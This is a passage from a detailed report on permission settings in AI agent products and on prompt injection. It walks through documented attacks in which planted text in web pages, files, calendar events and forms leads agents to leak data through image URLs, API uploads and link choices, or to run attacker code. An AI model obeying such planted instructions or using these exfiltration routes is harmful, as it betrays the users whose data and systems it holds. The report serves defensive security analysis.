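Some tasks can't be done through a connector or a website. If the supplier provides order information only through an old desktop program, Claude may use computer use to operate the program through screenshots, clicks and typing. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order of preference as connectors, then the browser, then the screen. Anthropic says that retrieving Slack messages takes seconds through a connector, but takes much longer and is more error-prone through the screen. Computer use is in beta for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers and is not available on Team or Enterprise plans.

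Claude asks before it accesses each application, but the permission covers the whole application. Permission to use a mail program, for example, includes its "Send" button. By contrast, a connector can have separate tools for reading and sending email, and the browser extension can ask about each website. Finer rules are hard to build for applications because the software controlling the screen often has only an image and a position to click, with no tool name or web address to check.

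Anthropic also scans for signs of prompt injection, blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and lets users block others. Claude's training discourages it from transferring money, deleting files or handling sensitive data. But Anthropic warns users to block sensitive apps rather than rely on this training, and computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the applications.

Limiting which applications Claude can access does not fully separate them. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, Chrome may open the page even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening. As with any web request, the address could contain private data, which would then be sent to the site.

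### Flaws in the software link

If the software connecting the browser to the agent has a flaw, an attacker might be able to send text from a web page as the user's own request, without having to get the model to mistake web page text for the user's instructions.

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi Security found such a flaw, which he named ShadowPrompt, in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension accepted certain messages from web pages at any address ending in claude.ai and passed them to Claude as requests. One of these addresses hosted a CAPTCHA component made by another company. A bug in that component let outside websites run code at that address and send instructions from there to the extension.

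The user only had to visit a malicious page for the attack to work. In Koi Security's demonstration, the attacker obtained lasting access to a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The extension had more than 3 million users, though the company's figure does not show how many had a vulnerable version. Training Claude to distrust instructions in web pages would have helped only a little, because Claude received the attacker's instructions through the same channel as the user's requests.

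Yomtov reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept such messages only from the exact claude.ai address. Koi Security advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later. The CAPTCHA company fixed its own bug on February 19, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaw in March, after both fixes.

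The link between the web and the desktop can also be vulnerable. On November 4, 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a signed-in claude.ai session could send commands to the desktop agent through Dispatch, a feature that Anthropic planned to retire.

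## How permission settings combine

The agent can do only what the manager's logins and tokens allow in Notion, in Asana and on the supplier's website. Within that limit, several settings determine whether an action runs and whether Claude asks first. Different people control these settings, which don't all combine in the same way.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Account rights | The connected service and the people who share content there | What the account may read or change |
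| Organization restrictions | Owners of a Team or Enterprise plan | Which tools and websites Claude may use, and whether members may waive approval |
| Tool permission | The user | One tool of one connector |
| Site permission | The user | One website in the browser |
| Permission mode | The user | When Claude asks first, across a whole session |
| Fixed rules | Anthropic | Browser actions that always need consent or that Claude may not take |

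Connector calls depend on the tool permission, and browser actions on the site permission and the fixed rules. The mode affects both.

Account rights, organization restrictions and fixed rules can only narrow what the user allows. But when the tool permission and the mode differ, the looser of the two sometimes applies.

### What an organization can rule out

Anthropic lets an owner set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override that choice. "Blocked" is the strongest setting because Claude can neither see nor call the tool. Anthropic enforces it on its own servers, so a hostile instruction cannot make Claude use the tool.

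Since May 28, 2026, Enterprise plans have also been able to set connector permissions through custom roles, which give groups of employees their own settings. Anthropic describes how Claude works out what an employee may do with a tool:

1. If the employee has several roles, Claude takes the most permissive one.
2. It compares that role with the organization-wide setting and applies the stricter of the two.
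3. The result limits what the employee can choose. If it is "Needs approval", the option "Always allow" disappears from the employee's menu.

Because of the first step, administrators cannot remove a permission by adding a stricter role. Suppose one role lets all staff comment in Asana and another blocks contractors from commenting. A contractor who has both roles can still comment. To prevent this, the administrator has to take the contractor out of the group that has the first role or block the tool for everyone.

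These mistakes are hard to notice because employees see the same message whether a role or the organization-wide setting restricted the tool. Custom roles also don't apply to owners, so an owner who tests the settings with their own account may see options that employees lack. If the permissions fail to load, Claude denies access. These rules don't cover connectors that employees run on their own computers.

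Cowork has another organization setting, which controls whether members may use "Always allow" for connector tools that write. It is off by default. According to Anthropic, while it is off, members must approve these tools in each task, and Cowork ignores any "Always allow" choices they saved earlier. This applies even if the organization-wide setting and every role are set to "Always allow".

### Modes and tool permissions

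In Manual mode, Claude asks the user before it acts. In Auto, an automated check reviews proposed actions and can block them. In Skip, Claude generally neither asks nor runs the check. The outcome for a connector tool also depends on that tool's own permission. In late November 2026, Anthropic gave these combinations:

| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
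| Manual | Runs | Claude asks | Claude asks | Denied |
| Auto | Runs with no prompt and no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Claude asks | Denied |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | Claude asks | Denied |

When a permission is set to "Always allow" or "Needs approval", the looser of that setting and the mode applies. "Always allow" removes the prompts that Manual mode would show, and Skip mode removes the prompts that "Needs approval" would cause. "Always ask" and "Blocked" apply in every mode.

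In Auto mode, the automated check skips connector tools set to "Always allow". If the connector marks a tool as destructive, such as one that deletes data, Claude still checks it or asks the user.

Changing a tool from "Needs approval" to "Always allow" saves a prompt in Manual. In Auto, the tool usually runs without a prompt anyway, so the change saves few prompts and removes the check. Someone who moves from Manual to Auto should probably change any "Always allow" tools back to "Needs approval", even though the name suggests more interruptions.

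The name "Needs approval" is also a problem for organizations. Anthropic says in its guide to roles that members confirm each call to a tool the organization has limited to "Needs approval", but it says in its guide to Cowork that tools on "Needs approval" can run in Auto without asking. It is unclear which applies when an owner chose the setting, and the same question arises for the rule about approving write tools in each task. An owner who needs a person to approve every write should test this in Auto or make Auto unavailable to members.

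"Always ask" gives the user a prompt even in Skip, but it has several limits:

- It covers only the chosen tool. Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool, in the same connector or a different one, without asking.
- The user's answer replaces Auto's check for that tool, so nothing screens the call if the user approves it carelessly.
- Choosing "Always allow" later, even from a phone, cancels it.
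- A scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

The first limit matters most for private information. If the manager sets the tool that opens Asana tasks to "Always ask", a search tool might still return text from the same tasks. Notion may also return the text if a colleague copied it there. "Always ask" works better for an action that only one tool can perform, such as sending email from a particular account, although the agent may still be able to do it through the browser. In November 2026, Anthropic was still rolling the option out, and it did not yet fully work in Dispatch or research.

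### How Claude knows that a tool only reads

Two of these rules depend on what a tool does. Organizations can require approval for write tools, and Auto still checks destructive tools on "Always allow". In both cases, Claude relies on tool annotations, which are labels that the connector's maker attaches to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels that bear on risk, along with what a client should assume if a label is missing:

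| Label | What it declares | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It may change something |
| Destructive | Its changes may do more than add something new | It may be destructive |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it may be unsafe |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems or people | It does |

These labels are only the maker's claims. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. During discussion of the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. The compromise was that clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

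Labels are optional, and Anthropic says that most custom connectors have none. Cowork treats a tool without a read-only label as one that can write, so when an organization disallows "Always allow" for write tools, members have to approve every tool on those connectors. For example, an employee may need to approve even a simple search of the company's own project database.

This is irritating but sensible, because a tool with a name such as `get_report` may do more than read. A company that runs its own server can fix the problem by labeling its tools accurately. Permitting "Always allow" across the organization is quicker, but it also lets members waive approval for real write tools on other connectors.

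A missing label may have the opposite effect in Auto, making Cowork less cautious. Under the protocol, clients should assume that an unlabeled tool may be destructive, but Anthropic describes its exception as covering tools that the connector marks as destructive. If the exception requires an explicit mark, an unlabeled delete tool set to "Always allow" would run without a check.

An accurately labeled tool can still pose important risks. The protocol's maintainers advise makers to label a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something, as posting an Asana comment does. But a wrong comment can mislead colleagues, and deleting it later won't undo that. If the manager puts commenting on "Always allow" in Auto, Claude can post all 12 comments without a prompt or an automated check.

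A label also describes a tool on its own. A Model Context Protocol post gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do in that session. The post recommends using labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, and using network controls or sandboxes where someone needs a guarantee.

### Permissions for websites

In the browser, users grant permission by site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that when Claude runs as a Cowork session in Chrome's side panel, it asks before each browser action under the Manual setting. The user can allow that action, allow all actions on the website or refuse. In the older side panel, the user instead approves a plan that names the websites and the approach, and Claude works within that plan.

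On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can limit Claude to a list of approved sites or block specific sites. These lists apply regardless of what the user has permitted.

Once the manager allows everything on the supplier's website, that site permission covers the button that cancels an order as well as the search box. Anthropic therefore requires Claude to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, even on a site that the user always allows.

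Some rules apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to:

- change permission settings
- grant authorizations
- enter potentially sensitive information into websites
- permanently delete files, emails or messages.

Other actions are prohibited even if the user agrees. They include making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments, handling credit card or ID data, modifying system files, and following instructions in emails or web pages.

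Anthropic has moved at least one action between these lists. At the end of August 2026, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed permanent deletion as prohibited. By November 12, Claude could do it with the user's permission. This makes the agent more useful for clearing out an inbox, but whether it permanently deletes something now depends on the user's answer to a prompt.

These rules are harder to enforce than a list of blocked sites, because software cannot easily predict what a click will do or detect sensitive text. In Skip, no automated check reviews the agent's actions, so the rules presumably depend on Claude recognizing protected and prohibited actions itself. The ban on following instructions in emails is especially hard to enforce, because a user may reasonably ask Claude to do what a colleague's email requests.

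The browser rules also don't fully apply to connectors. Deleting an email on a website requires consent in every mode, but in Skip mode a connector tool that deletes email can run without a prompt if it is set to "Needs approval". Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, but Anthropic describes no similar rule for records in services such as Notion and Asana.

### Default settings by plan

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto from August 14. On October 22, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. The company's supporting tests covered Claude Code, not Cowork tasks involving documents and connectors.

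| Plan | Default mode in late November 2026 | Whether users can waive approval for write tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | Auto, as the change rolls out | Yes |
| Team | Auto, as the change rolls out, unless an owner keeps Manual as the default | Only if an owner permits it |
| Enterprise | Manual, except in the Chrome side panel, where it is Auto | Only if an owner permits it |

People who have already chosen a mode keep it. Members of Team and Enterprise plans can switch to Auto even if their default is Manual, unless an owner makes Auto unavailable. Anthropic says it will email Enterprise administrators before it makes Auto the default for their organizations.

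An Enterprise employee may therefore start the same task in Manual from the desktop app and in Auto from Chrome. The merged version of chat and Cowork offers only Auto and Manual.

### Counting prompts in the status update

The status update requires 29 connector and browser calls: 12 Asana reads, 4 browser actions, 1 new Notion page and 12 Asana comments. The counts below leave out the local notes. They apply when the manager approves each call separately instead of allowing everything on the supplier's website, Auto's check flags nothing, and the order number is not sensitive.

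| Settings | Prompts | Calls that only Auto's check reviews | Calls with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, everything on "Needs approval" | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual, Asana reads on "Always allow" | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Auto, Asana reads on "Always allow" | 0 | 17 | 12 |
| Auto, Asana reads on "Always allow" and comments on "Always ask" | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Skip, Asana reads on "Always allow" and comments on "Always ask" | 12 | 0 | 17 |
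| Auto, everything on "Needs approval" | 0 | 29 | 0 |

In Manual, setting the Asana reads to "Always allow" saves the manager 12 prompts. If the manager later switches to Auto, the setting no longer saves any prompts, but those 12 calls still run without a check. Changing the reads back to "Needs approval" adds the check without interrupting the manager.

Setting comments to "Always ask" restores 12 prompts for text that colleagues will see under the manager's name. Colleagues will also see the new Notion page, so the manager might want to approve that too, for a total of 13 prompts. People may not read such prompts carefully.

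Organization settings can also change the count. If a company uses Manual and doesn't permit "Always allow" for write tools, the manager can still reduce the count to 17 prompts, provided the Asana connector labels its read tools. If the company uses a custom Asana connector that doesn't label them, the count returns to 29. The real number may be lower, because Anthropic describes these approvals as "per task", which suggests that one answer can cover a tool until the task ends.

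### Approval rules at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork decides whether to ask for approval mainly by the type of action. In prerelease documentation, Microsoft says that the agent asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. The approval button names the action, for example "Send", and some prompts preview the content. *Copilot Cowork common questions* adds that prompts for medium- and high-risk actions show a risk level.

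The user can approve one action or all pending actions together, or choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. A side panel lists the actions the user has exempted. These exemptions are narrower than Claude's "Always allow", which carries over to other tasks.

Microsoft says the agent does not take sensitive actions without explicit consent. This is true only if one answer counts as consent to later actions the user has not seen. If the manager chose "Don't ask again" after the first of 12 project comments, and Copilot treated the others as similar, it could post the remaining 11 without asking.

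Microsoft sets permissions for browser tasks by site and action. The agent shows an approval card before it submits personal data or changes something. It also follows the restrictions that the employer already applies to Edge, such as web filtering and data loss prevention rules.

Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists payments among the actions that the user must approve or complete personally, whereas Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases. For scheduled tasks, Copilot may ask for approvals during setup so that later runs can proceed unattended. Anthropic's Cowork has a similar option, "Allow for all scheduled runs". With either product, the user may approve a message weeks before the agent writes it.

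OpenAI lets users choose how much ChatGPT may do in a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It approves low-risk actions automatically. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
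- **Allow all actions:** It performs supported actions without further prompts.

The first level has the same name as Claude's "Always ask" but applies to a whole app rather than a single tool. Users can also set different levels for two accounts in the same app. They can't make "Allow all actions" the default for every app, but they may be able to choose it for a particular app or account.

With "Allow read actions", the status update would probably produce 13 prompts for the Notion page and the comments. The cloud browser would add at least one more because, according to MacStories, it asks for approval by default before using a website. The total of at least 14 is about half of the 29 prompts in Cowork's strictest example, mainly because the 12 Asana reads need no approval. "Allow low-risk actions" might not reduce the number much, since OpenAI lists sending comments and creating records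 among the actions that may need more review.

OpenAI says that even on a website the user has already allowed, ChatGPT asks again before sensitive activities such as making purchases or sharing personal information. OpenAI keeps the website permissions for Chrome and for the desktop app's built-in browser on separate settings pages, so users who want to withdraw permissions have to check both.

For local files and commands, OpenAI separates what the agent can reach from who reviews its requests. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, explains that a user can have an automatic reviewer handle requests to go beyond the workspace. Using the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. Full access is a separate mode that lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without approval.

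Company workspaces have their own defaults, which OpenAI lists as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" or "Never ask", depending on the workspace and app. Members of managed workspaces cannot use "Always allow" to give an app action lasting approval. Cowork by default places a similar restriction on Team and Enterprise members for write tools.

OpenAI also lets administrators decide what happens when an approved app gains new tools. For apps that support this setting, they can enable all new actions, enable only new read actions or disable new actions. If a project-tracking app gained a tool for deleting projects, an administrator who had chosen either of the last two options would have to enable the tool before ChatGPT could use it.

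## How outside text becomes a leak or an unwanted action

The prompt counts for the status update assume that the agent makes only the 29 calls the manager's request needs. Permission settings determine whether a call runs, but the model chooses which calls to write, and prompt injection changes that choice. An attack has three stages: text from an outsider reaches the agent (entry), the model acts on it (redirection), and the resulting action leaks something or does damage (effect).

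Suppose someone breaks into the supplier's website and adds an instruction to the order page for AI assistants to paste the customer's project notes into the delivery inquiry form. The agent reads the instruction along with the delivery date. If the model mistakes it for a step in the task, the agent types the notes into the form and submits them.

### Who can write where the agent reads

| Source | Who can put text there | When the agent reads it |
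|---|---|---|
| Notion pages | Guests, people who may comment, and colleagues who paste in text from elsewhere | When it searches or opens a page |
| Asana tasks | Outside collaborators, and anyone who fills in a form that creates tasks | When it reads the project |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When it searches or summarizes the inbox |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | When it checks the schedule |
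| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post comments and intruders | When it looks something up |
| Downloaded files | The file's author, or a website that starts a download | When it works in the folder |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the connector or wrote the extension | When it loads the list of tools |

A public form may be the easiest way into a company's workspace, because its purpose is to collect text from strangers. In September 2025, Willison described an attack on Salesforce's AI agent in which Noma Security submitted an inquiry containing instructions through a sales inquiry form. The agent followed the instructions only when an employee later asked it about the inquiry. An attacker could use an Asana form that creates tasks in the same way.

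Email is similar, since a stranger needs only an address to send a message the agent might read. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a report by the security company Menlo, according to which 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars, but only 20% to their financial accounts. Withholding access to financial accounts may help less than people expect, because an inbox can contain bank statements as well as messages from attackers.

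Tool descriptions can affect the agent before it calls any tool. Notion warns people who connect outside services to its AI agents that tool names and descriptions enter the agent's context. A malicious server could therefore put instructions in them that the user might never see.

Even when a company controls who has an account in its Notion workspace, a page may contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's complaint that an employee pasted in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that checking a connector for malware does not make the data it fetches safe. A GitHub connector that passes every check can still load a file containing an attacker's instructions.

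Anthropic had a close call of this kind in its own Slack. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested the company's defenses by sending an employee a phishing email with a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When staff investigating the attack later shared the prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and could find it there. The staff added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

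The employee had run the prompt, so Claude received the attacker's instructions as the user's own request. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails does little against this attack, because the instructions come through the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. In March 2026, Oasis Security found another way to make an attacker's instructions look like the user's request. A link to claude.ai could open a chat that already contained instructions the user could not see but Claude would read.

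An injection may also outlast the session where it first appears. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, connected folders and the working files of scheduled agents as places where malicious text could persist. The agent would then load it again each time it started.

### How the text changes the task

In several of the cases below, attackers wrote the planted text to look like part of the work, such as a company procedure or a guide to analyzing documents. An agent cannot simply ignore every instruction in a project's files, because some of them are useful. A manager who writes "use the new template" in an Asana task probably wants the agent to use it.

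A vague request makes the attacker's job easier. Posting project notes on the supplier's website is plainly a separate action if the manager asked only for the delivery date, but it could pass for part of the assignment if the manager said "sort out whatever the supplier needs".

The agent may also do both what the user asked and what the attacker wants, so a sensible answer is poor evidence that nothing else happened. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by Check Point Research in which ChatGPT answered the victim's question as usual. In the same turn, it collected data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker.

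Sometimes the attacker only needs to change the content of a call that the user wanted. If the altered order page gives a false delivery date, the agent might copy it to the Notion page and all 12 Asana comments. The agent would still make exactly the 29 calls the manager expected, and the only sign of trouble would be the date, which the manager had asked it to look up.

Recognizing an attack helps only if it happens before the agent acts. Salt Labs, a security research group, sent an email with hidden instructions to Manus, another AI agent, which flagged them as malicious. The researchers then encoded the content in an unusual form. According to TechRadar, Manus decoded it, ran the code and told the owner only afterwards. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

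### How data gets out

An email can leak private data to an attacker even when it is addressed only to the agent's own user. Agents commonly ask the user before they send email, but in May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. An injected instruction could make the agent include an image from an outside website in the email, with private data in the image's address. When the user opened the email, the mail program requested the image and so sent the data to that website. The data could include OneDrive links that let anyone holding them download a file.

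Edits to a shared page expose data to everyone who can open it. If someone at the supplier is a guest on the project's Notion page, the agent could leak the manager's private notes by copying them there, even though the notes would never leave Notion. A comment on an Asana task could also leak the notes if outside collaborators follow the task. Edits can also contain images from other websites, which leak data the same way images in email do.

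A web form or search box sends whatever the agent types to the site's owner. The agent has to type an order number into a search box during the status update, so a rule that blocked all typing would also stop it from finding the delivery date. If Claude recognizes private text as sensitive, it should ask before entering it.

Web addresses can carry data, so Anthropic limits which ones Claude's web fetch tool may open. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed a gap in that limit. Web fetch could also follow links on pages it had already opened (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website with links for the letters of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Claude never had to build a forbidden address, because its choice among permitted ones conveyed the information. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping web fetch from following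 links on pages it had fetched.

The least visible way for data to leak is through a permitted network address. In the Salesforce attack, the company allowed images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT's code could not reach the open internet, but it could use an internal OpenAI service for installing software. The attacker used this service to pass messages between code running for different accounts. OpenAI has closed that route.

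An attacker who wants to cause damage does not need any of these ways to get data out. Deleting a project, paying a false invoice or running a malicious program harms the victim even if no data reaches the attacker.

### Why the network settings miss most exits

Cowork's network egress settings limit where traffic may go, but only for code running in the sandbox. A network filter can only stop traffic that passes through it, and the tools that Anthropic lists as exempt send their requests from elsewhere:

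| What makes the request | Where the request starts | Do the egress settings apply? | Other ways to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude runs | The sandbox | Yes | Not needed for this traffic |
| Web search | Anthropic's servers | No | An owner can turn it off |
| Web fetch | Anthropic's servers | No | It opens only search results and addresses the user has shared |
| Remote connectors | Anthropic's servers | No | An owner can block tools |
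| Claude in Chrome | The user's browser | No | An owner can restrict websites or turn it off |

An administrator who blocks every destination in the "network egress" setting stops Claude's scripts from contacting the internet, but the agent can still post to Notion or submit a form on the supplier's website. This is easy to miss because an administrator might reasonably expect a setting with that name to cover all outgoing data.

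Owners set one list of allowed or blocked sites for both Claude in Chrome and Cowork's built-in browser, but they still have to set it separately from the egress rules and the connector permissions.

Local extensions also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved them out of Cowork's virtual machine because some needed to work with other programs on the computer, and because running them inside it made them harder to audit.

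The boundary differs for companies that run Claude Desktop with models hosted by another provider. Anthropic says that in this setup one list of allowed hosts governs both web fetch and sandbox commands, because both send their traffic from the user's side. It adds that the list does not cover web search, because web search still runs on the provider's servers.

Sending all traffic through a single filter would solve only part of the problem. The filter would have to allow Notion and Asana for the agent to do its work. If it checked only the destination, it could not distinguish the status page from a page containing stolen notes.

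### A leak through Anthropic's own address

PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated this weakness two days after Cowork's release and described the test in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A user connected a folder of confidential real estate documents and uploaded a file that looked like a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The file also contained instructions in text too small and faint for a person to see. The user then asked Cowork to analyze the documents with the skill.

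Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The document contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork's virtual machine blocked most outbound traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's API, so the upload went through. It reached the attacker's account because the attacker had supplied their own API key.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The user could have seen the upload by expanding the command's details, but would have had to know what to look for. Anthropic's guidance at the time told users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this was unfair to non-programmers. The criticism seems justified here, because the instructions were invisible and the destination belonged to Anthropic.

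PromptArmor ran this test with Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. These demonstrations show that the attack could work, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found this upload route in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, as he explains in *Claude Pirate* on his blog, Embrace The Red. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. Oasis Security then used the same route in its March 2026 attack on claude.ai. By the time Oasis published its findings, Anthropic had fixed the flaw involving hidden instructions in links but was still working on the other issues, according to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*.

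Anthropic later reported that a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's interface and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for an attacker. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot otherwise distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

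This is a strong fix for one route, since it does not depend on the model detecting anything. But the published account covers the virtual machine on the user's computer, and Anthropic has since moved new tasks on individual plans to the cloud. A company that relies on this protection should ask Anthropic whether its cloud sandboxes make the same check.

Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed domains as places Claude could safely contact. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use everything the domain offers, which for Anthropic's own domain included uploading files to any account.

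### Two leaks from Notion's AI

Notion's own agents had a similar problem in September 2025. The security company CodeIntegrity prepared a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but contained hidden text resembling an internal work instruction. A user uploaded it to Notion and asked the agent, which was using Claude Sonnet 4, to summarize it. The agent collected client names and revenue figures from the workspace, put them into a web address and passed the address to its search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the request delivered the data to the researchers' server.

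The test appeared a day after Notion released these agents. Notion responded within days, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). The company said it had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attachments, and would require users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators were also able to turn off the agents' web access.

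In January 2026, PromptArmor reported a leak by a different route. Hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of the findings, describes a résumé with hidden instructions that led Notion's AI to update a hiring tracker and add an image whose address contained the tracker's text. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside address, but it had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user refused.

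Notion's earlier changes focused on the agent opening links, but here the user's browser made the request. The approval prompt was reasonable but came too late. Such a prompt protects data only if the software waits for the answer before doing anything that could send the data.

Both attacks targeted Notion's AI rather than Claude using Notion's connector, so neither shows that Cowork would have leaked the same records. They still matter to Cowork users because any agent that works in Notion can pick up malicious instructions from an uploaded file and leak data through a page edit.

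### From a calendar entry to the user's computer

LayerX, a browser security company, showed how an outsider's text could lead to damage beyond stolen data. Its test, published on February 9, 2026, combined a Google Calendar connector with a Claude Desktop extension that could run commands on the user's computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download code from a website and run it. The instructions were in plain view and used no special tricks.

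Claude ran the code, and LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions with more than 10,000 active users. It recommended against using MCP connectors on any system where security matters.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson said the victim would need to have installed the tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic compared this to installing any other third-party software.

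Anthropic's objection matters for judging how many people were at risk, because the figure of 10,000 users does not show how many had also connected a calendar and turned off prompts for a tool that runs commands. LayerX's advice to avoid connectors altogether is much broader than its test supports, because the damage depended on one especially powerful extension.

But the comparison with ordinary software leaves out how the two tools worked together. Most programs do not run commands because a stranger sent the user a calendar invitation. The user approved a calendar connector and an extension separately, without being told either time that text from one could control the other. LayerX's stronger argument is that Claude should get explicit consent before passing calendar text to a tool that can run code.

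Google had a comparable problem with its Gemini model. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* reports that in January the security company Miggo showed how calendar invitations could expose private data. Both were vulnerable because a calendar accepts text from outsiders, while its owner tends to think of it as personal.

### Attacks in real use

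All of the leaks above came from researchers' tests, which are becoming frequent. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that had broken AI agents within ten days in July, including one that attacked Claude for Chrome. There is less evidence that criminals use these methods, but it grew over 2026.

In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported hidden instructions on live websites, including the first attempt it had seen to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In April, Google published a larger survey based on a public archive of web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. The same week, the security company Forcepoint found working examples by searching public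 websites for phrases typical of such instructions.

These attacks are hard to count because many harmless pages also contain injection text. Google found that research papers, security articles and teaching materials produced many false alarms. Among the real attempts, a small number asked the AI to send data, and one of these tried to get a computer's password file. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind researchers had published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research on a large scale.

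By July, the security company Zscaler had found two campaigns with clearer criminal aims. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a fake documentation page that told programming agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license, with a payment that would have gone to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat the fake site as genuine. Both operators had manipulated search results so that agents were more likely to find their pages.

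Zscaler then ran its own agent against the websites with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the false DeBank site as genuine, but neither did so when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. The websites were real attacks, but the payments happened in Zscaler's tests and do not show that anyone lost money.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The security company Forever Security said that by late October it had found a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but told an AI agent to install malware and send away session tokens, which can give access to the user's accounts.

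TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The researchers could not determine how the file got into the Downloads folder, but suspected a website had downloaded it without the user's consent. They reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which look for such instruction files by design. This does not show that Cowork would react the same way, but it is a good reason not to connect a whole Downloads folder to a desktop agent.

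These findings show that attackers are trying to give agents instructions, but they provide little evidence of how often agents obey. Google's survey left out social media, and an archive of public pages does not include what outsiders write in private Notion workspaces, Asana projects or inboxes. Those private sources matter most to connector users but are the hardest to study.

Victims may also not notice a leak. Anthropic points out that after an injection causes one, the log contains only a successful, authorized call. A small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that few exist, although assuming large hidden losses would be equally wrong.

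### Counting the paths

A rough way to compare setups is to multiply the number of sources outsiders can write to by the number of channels they could use to get data out. Each combination is one possible path for stolen data, so a setup with five sources and five channels has 25.

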